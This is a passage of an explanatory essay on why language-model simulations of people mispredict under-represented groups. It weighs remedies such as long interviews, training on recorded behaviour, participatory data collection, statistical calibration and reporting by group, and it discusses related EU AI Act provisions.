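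The simulated residents average 14.63, and all report at least some ability. The planners conclude that older residents are hesitant but can manage with support. They pay for a clear guide and a telephone helpline, and close the office where people used to apply in person.

In reality, about 8,630 of these residents would say they cannot do any of the seven tasks. A helpline is of little use to someone who has never opened a browser. If each of them needed a half-hour appointment, the city would need more than 4,300 hours of unbudgeted staff time.

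The planners might not notice the mistake even after the launch. Applications would come from people who can use a computer, and the low number from older residents could look like a lack of need. Testing the website on simulated users would probably not have helped if those users were as orderly as the simulated shoppers.

If the planners also asked the simulated residents about loneliness, using a model with Mistral's errors, the answers would make older people look much lonelier than young adults. The planners might spend the whole companionship budget on visits to the elderly. Together, the two simulations would suggest that older people need company but can fill in their own forms. The city would then send visitors to many older people who were not lonely and leave them without help applying for heating money.

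The planners would have discovered the error about computers by talking to a few of these residents. If they had picked five at random and asked them the seven questions, the chance that none would have answered "not at all" to all seven is about 1 in 20,000.

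## What makes models more reliable for under-represented groups?

A remedy helps only if it addresses the cause of the error. A long interview gives a model information about a person that a demographic label leaves out, and training on people's recorded behavior can correct tendencies that assistants acquire in post-training. Both methods help little when researchers rarely interview or record members of the group. Researchers can also use real people's answers to correct a simulated average, but for a small group the corrected average is often no more precise than an average of the real answers alone.

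### Interviewing one person at length

Pooled models mispredict minorities partly because their input contains no information about the person choosing. Adding a few facts about the person rarely fixes this, since Binz and colleagues found that such facts hardly changed predictions for individuals. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model much more information about each person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. The script had 99 questions, on topics from childhood to policing, and the interviewer asked an average of about 80 follow-up questions per person. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript into a prompt and told GPT-4o to answer as that person.

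On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups was 12.4 percentage points when the model was given only a person's age, gender, race and ideology. With interviews, it was 7.9 points. The gap between racial groups fell from 3.3 to 2.1 points, and the gap between men and women, already small, hardly changed.

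The racial result was weak evidence from the start. Accuracy varied between individuals with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and only 53 participants were Asian, so that group's average had a standard error of about 0.8 points. A 1.2-point change in the gap could be partly chance. Still, Joon Sung Park, who led the study, gives a plausible explanation in Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. He says that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so models "don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often".

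In November 2026, Park and colleagues published a revised analysis in which Claude Opus 5.5 simulated the same people. They dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated interview questions. The table shows how often the model chose exactly the answer the person had given.

| What the model knew about the person | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Age, gender, race and ideology | 60.4% |
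| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |

Detailed information again made predictions much more accurate on average, but it did not reliably make accuracy more equal across groups. Interviews alone did not significantly narrow the ideological gap, and they widened the racial one. Survey answers narrowed the ideological gap, with or without the interview. The wider racial gap is hard to reconcile with Park's earlier explanation, at least for this newer model.

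The accuracy gap between two groups can widen even when a model improves for both. If accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent for one group and from 58 to 66 percent for another, the gap doubles from two points to four. Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. A researcher comparing the two groups' opinions should worry about the wider gap, while someone in the second group who wants a useful assistant may care more about the eight-point gain.

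The survey answers had an advantage over the interview because the researchers removed only the questions the model was answering and left closely related ones in its input. When the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, its input could include their view of sex between young teenagers. Still, people took a median of 55 minutes to complete the surveys, about half as long as the interview, so a good questionnaire may be the quicker way to describe someone to a model.

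Some errors remained however much information the model was given about the person. In economic games where participants divided or invested real money, the simulated players were still too rational. This error seems to come from the model rather than missing information about the player.

Interviews also favor people who find them easy. Adults without a high school degree made up 2.3 percent of the sample, against a recruitment target of 10.6 percent. The interviews were in English and relied on Whisper to transcribe the answers. The system stopped recording after about four seconds of silence, which could cut off someone who stutters or needs time to find a word. A three-year-old could not have taken part. Interviews may therefore also work worst for the people whom demographic labels describe worst.

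After designing the study and collecting the data, three members of the team founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, so they have an interest in the method's success. They do not argue that simulations should replace people, and they write that anyone who needs accurate estimates of effects for subgroups has to check the simulation against data from those subgroups first.

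### Training on recorded behavior

If the fault is in the model, another option is to train it on what people did. Centaur improved on new tasks this way. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious attempt with Chiron, which they released in November 2026 in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. To build it, they trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on three tasks at once.

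Chiron's first task is to score a person on 109 traits, from extraversion to respect for tradition, using records such as questionnaire answers, essays or social media posts. It calculates the scores directly from its internal activity because models that write their ratings as text tend to exaggerate desirable traits and give different people similar scores. Its second task is to predict answers that the researchers withheld from the person's records.

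In the third task, Chiron learns to reproduce the spread of answers in an experiment. Published papers usually report averages and standard deviations but not each participant's answers, so the researchers built virtual participants. They took answers that language models had given in simulations of 63 experiments, reweighted them, and edited as few as possible until the averages, spreads and effects matched the published human figures. The total training loss was

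total loss = prediction loss + 8 × measurement loss + population loss.

In tests on people or records outside the training data, Chiron correctly predicted 50.4 percent of withheld answers, averaged over 29 questionnaires and other sources. Three leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 39.3 and 41.8 percent. On 15 new experiments, Chiron's average error in Cohen's *d* was 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the same three models. Chiron also produced fewer false positives, correctly finding no significant effect in 14 of the comparisons that were not significant in people, while the other models did so in 2 to 5. But it detected only 20 of the effects that were significant in people, and the others detected 29 to 31.

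Chiron's headline accuracy overstates its advantage on unfamiliar material. On four questionnaires outside its prediction training, it scored 39.1 percent and GPT-6 Sol scored 37.0. More than a third of its overall lead over GPT-6 Sol comes from three of the 29 sources, none of which tests a person's own answers to a questionnaire. In two of them, Chiron assigns a label, such as a mental health condition, to someone's posts. In the third, a language model wrote the questions and answer options from people's blogs, so Chiron may partly have learned patterns in that model's output.

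The published results don't show whether Chiron narrows the gaps between populations, because Ye and colleagues report results for each source but not for any age group, nationality or diagnosis. The closest they come is the World Values Survey, on which Chiron scored 71.3 percent and GPT-6 Sol scored 69.8 percent. That difference of 1.5 points is about the standard error of either score. The test also had only 200 respondents, far too few to compare dozens of countries.

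The model's training data give some reason for doubt. About 86 percent of the records for the prediction task come from the Open Source Psychometrics Project, a website where visitors take personality tests out of curiosity. The World Values Survey supplies another 6 percent. Children and people who rarely use a computer are probably almost absent from the data.

A subtler weakness of the virtual participants is that a published standard deviation shows how widely answers varied but not who gave the unusual ones. If older participants in an experiment mostly chose 1 on a five-point scale and younger ones mostly chose 5, virtual participants could match the average and spread exactly without any connection between age and answer. This kind of training reduces flattening in a whole sample, but it cannot teach a model which people differ or why.

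### Collecting data with the people concerned

Data from the group itself addresses two causes of unreliability that better training methods do not: scarce data and reliance on second-hand descriptions. The clearest evidence comes from speech recognition, where training on recordings of people with impaired speech removed 41 percent of the errors for those who were hardest to understand. By contrast, with the constraints that Shen and colleagues derived mostly from children's language, models' scores rose only slightly with the age they were told to play.

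Members of an under-represented group can help decide what to record and which answers count as correct, as well as providing recordings themselves. An adviser with ADHD, for instance, could warn researchers that excluding people who miss too many trials removes the people the study is about. She might also suggest recording when each lapse of attention occurs.

One adviser from a group is not enough, though. The two autistic adults who judged the same 100 sentences for Rizvi and colleagues disagreed about half of them. If developers settle such disagreements by majority vote, they lose the less common views within the group, just as pooling data across a population can lose the views of the group itself. If they keep each rater's judgments separate, a model can learn that autistic people hold several views.

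This kind of data is sensitive, and members of small groups are easy to identify. Chiappone and colleagues, who simulated questionnaires on ADHD and autism, obtained informed consent and gave each participant a code made of three letters from the first name and three from the last, so Maria Rossi might become MARROS. The study had 26 participants, some recruited through university networks, and a classmate who saw the codes next to the interviews could probably work out who had described which symptoms. Random numbers would have worked just as well without revealing parts of participants' names.

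Park and colleagues spent more than six months working out consent procedures with their university's ethics board. They replaced names in the transcripts but warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from the same interview. For 25 years, participants can ask to have their data removed. The researchers publish totals, let other academics apply for individual survey answers, and have not released the interviews.

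The right to withdraw is easier to honor when developers put a person's transcript in a model's prompt than when they train the model on it. Deleting the transcript ends its use in prompts, but the only reliable way to remove its influence from a trained model is to train again without it. That is a reason to prefer prompts to training for people who are unsure about taking part, even where training would give better predictions.

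Participants' consent also does not protect the people on whom others later use the model. In one test, Chiron inferred people's mental health conditions, such as ADHD, from their tweets. It was right for 46 percent of 108 people, while the three leading models were right for 17 to 23 percent. A researcher might welcome this as progress in recognizing neurodivergent people, but an employer could run the same model on an applicant's posts without asking, and would be wrong about as often as right. Ye and colleagues prohibit using Chiron for covert surveillance, hiring or diagnosis, but they have little power to enforce this because they have published the model for download.

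A group may reasonably decide that it does not want models to predict its members better. Accurate speech recognition mainly benefits the speaker, but predicting who has ADHD, or which argument will persuade an isolated pensioner, may mainly benefit someone else. Organizations that represent the group are better placed than developers to judge who would benefit, provided that developers ask them before collecting the data.

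### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

Researchers who only need an average can leave the model as it is and correct its results through statistical calibration, which combines a large simulated sample with a smaller human one from the population in question. Hullman and colleagues contrast this approach with what they call heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a model matched people in one setting and then trust it in a similar one. They accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas but not for confirming a hypothesis, because the model may be biased in the new setting in ways the old one did not reveal.

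Suppose a health service wants to know what share of deaf adults would book appointments by text message. It simulates many thousands of deaf adults, and 0.62 of them say yes. It also asks 200 real deaf adults, of whom 0.41 say yes. Finally, it simulates those same 200 people, using the same model and the same kind of profile, and 0.60 of these twins say yes. The model is too high by 0.19 for people whose answers are known, so the service subtracts that error from the large simulation:

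corrected estimate = 0.62 + (0.41 − 0.60) = 0.43.

The correction removes the model's bias but adds uncertainty, since it depends on 200 people and their twins. If the large simulation is big enough to ignore its own sampling error, the standard error is

SE = √[(σ_H² + σ_T² − 2ρσ_Hσ_T)/*n*],

where σ_H and σ_T are the standard deviations of the human and twin answers, ρ is the correlation between each person's answer and their twin's, and *n* is 200. For yes-or-no answers, the squared standard deviation is the share saying yes times the share saying no, so it is 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242 for the people and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 for the twins. If the twins are no guide to which people say yes, ρ is zero and the standard error is √(0.482/200), or about 0.049.

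The 200 human answers alone have a standard error of √(0.242/200), or about 0.035. The corrected figure is unbiased but has a larger standard error, so the health service would have done better to ignore the simulation and report the human mean of 0.41.

For the full correction to help, the correlation has to exceed about 0.5. Researchers can also give the simulation less weight:

weighted estimate = 0.41 + *w*(0.62 − 0.60).

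A weight of 1 gives the full correction and a weight of 0 gives the human average. The best weight is ρσ_H/σ_T, which here is almost equal to the correlation ρ. With that weight, the standard error is the human sample's standard error multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), so if the researchers knew the right weight, the simulation could not make the estimate less precise.

| Correlation between people and twins | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, best weight | Human sample of equal precision |
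|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.033 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 267 |
| 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 313 |

Correlations this high are uncommon. In Zhang and Ma's tests of digital twins, most were below 0.30. At that level, the simulation is worth no more than about 20 extra participants. This may still be useful if each deaf participant needs an interpreter and takes weeks to recruit, but researchers would still need the survey.

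The correction must be measured in the group in question. If the service had measured the model's error in the general population and found it to be 0.05, it would have corrected 0.62 to 0.57 and been confident in a wrong estimate for deaf adults. The 200 people and the simulated profiles must also resemble the wider group. If the service recruited the 200 people online, it would miss deaf adults who are not online, and no formula would reveal the error.

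Even when every assumption holds, calibration corrects only an average, so the model's predictions would still be wrong for an individual deaf patient who uses the health service's chatbot.

### Accuracy by group and the law

Evaluating any of these remedies requires separate scores for the people it is supposed to help. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, interviews raised the overall score from about 60 to 69 percent, but one gap between groups grew, which readers could see only because the study reported scores by group.

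A useful report would give the number of people in each group along with the score, because a small sample can make a model look more or less accurate than it is. If a model is right for 70 percent of 50 people, each of whom answered one question, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 13 points on either side. With 500 people, it extends about 4 points. A group that makes up 5 percent of the population contributes about 50 people to an ordinary sample of 1,000, so researchers who want a reliable score have to recruit extra members. They should also report how consistently people in each group answer the same question twice, or readers may mistake noisy answers for a biased model.

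The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and access to public benefits. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the place and setting. Developers must also examine the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and try to correct those biases. Under strict conditions, the Act allows them to process sensitive information such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias, which they might need to do to find out whether a hiring tool fails autistic applicants.

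These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments in 2026 delayed them until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act would not prevent many of the errors that tests of these models have found. It does not generally cover market research with simulated customers, and the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A general chatbot that gives a child an unsuitable answer is also usually outside the high-risk category. Even where Article 10 applies, the representative data it requires do not guarantee accurate predictions for everyone. If 5 percent of the people in a training set belong to a minority, as in the population, the model can still be less accurate than a coin toss for that minority. Article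 13 is closer to what is needed because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. For most of the uses that the Act lists, developers must also enter these instructions in a public EU database, except in areas such as law enforcement and migration.

### Groups too small or varied for a label

One objection to all reporting by group is that some labels describe people too loosely to be useful. Theory-of-mind tests are among those that distinguish autistic from non-autistic people most clearly, with Cohen's *d* of 0.8 to 1.1. In a sample with equal numbers of both groups and equal variation within each, the label accounts for *d*²/(*d*² + 4) of the variation in scores, or 14 to 23 percent. The rest is variation within each group. A model given only the diagnosis would therefore make large errors in predicting most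 individuals' scores, however good its data.

The objection is right about prediction but weaker when applied to testing. A hospital that can't predict how one autistic patient will describe pain may still discover that its triage software underestimates pain in autistic patients by two points on average. The people checking the software need to know which patients are autistic, but the software can make its predictions without that information.

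Models may predict people better from a description of what they can do or need than from a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues' simulated pupils, for example, became much more realistic once the prompt listed the skills each one had mastered. Telling a chatbot "I take instructions literally" might likewise help it more than telling it "I am autistic". The first statement also reveals less about the user, although a company could still guess the diagnosis from enough such remarks.

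Some groups are too small even for testing. If 40 people in a country have a certain genetic condition that affects speech, and 12 agree to take part, the group's score will be little more than a collection of individual results. Splitting larger groups creates the same problem. A survey of 1,000 people might include 50 who are dyslexic, but only two or three who are also over 70 and grew up speaking another language.

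Developers can ask people in under-represented groups to try the product and report what went wrong, instead of relying on averages. They can also let users see and correct what a system assumes about them, as Chen and colleagues tried to do with their chatbot dashboard. A woman with a rare speech disorder could then tell the system to wait ten seconds before responding, even if no one had collected data on people like her.
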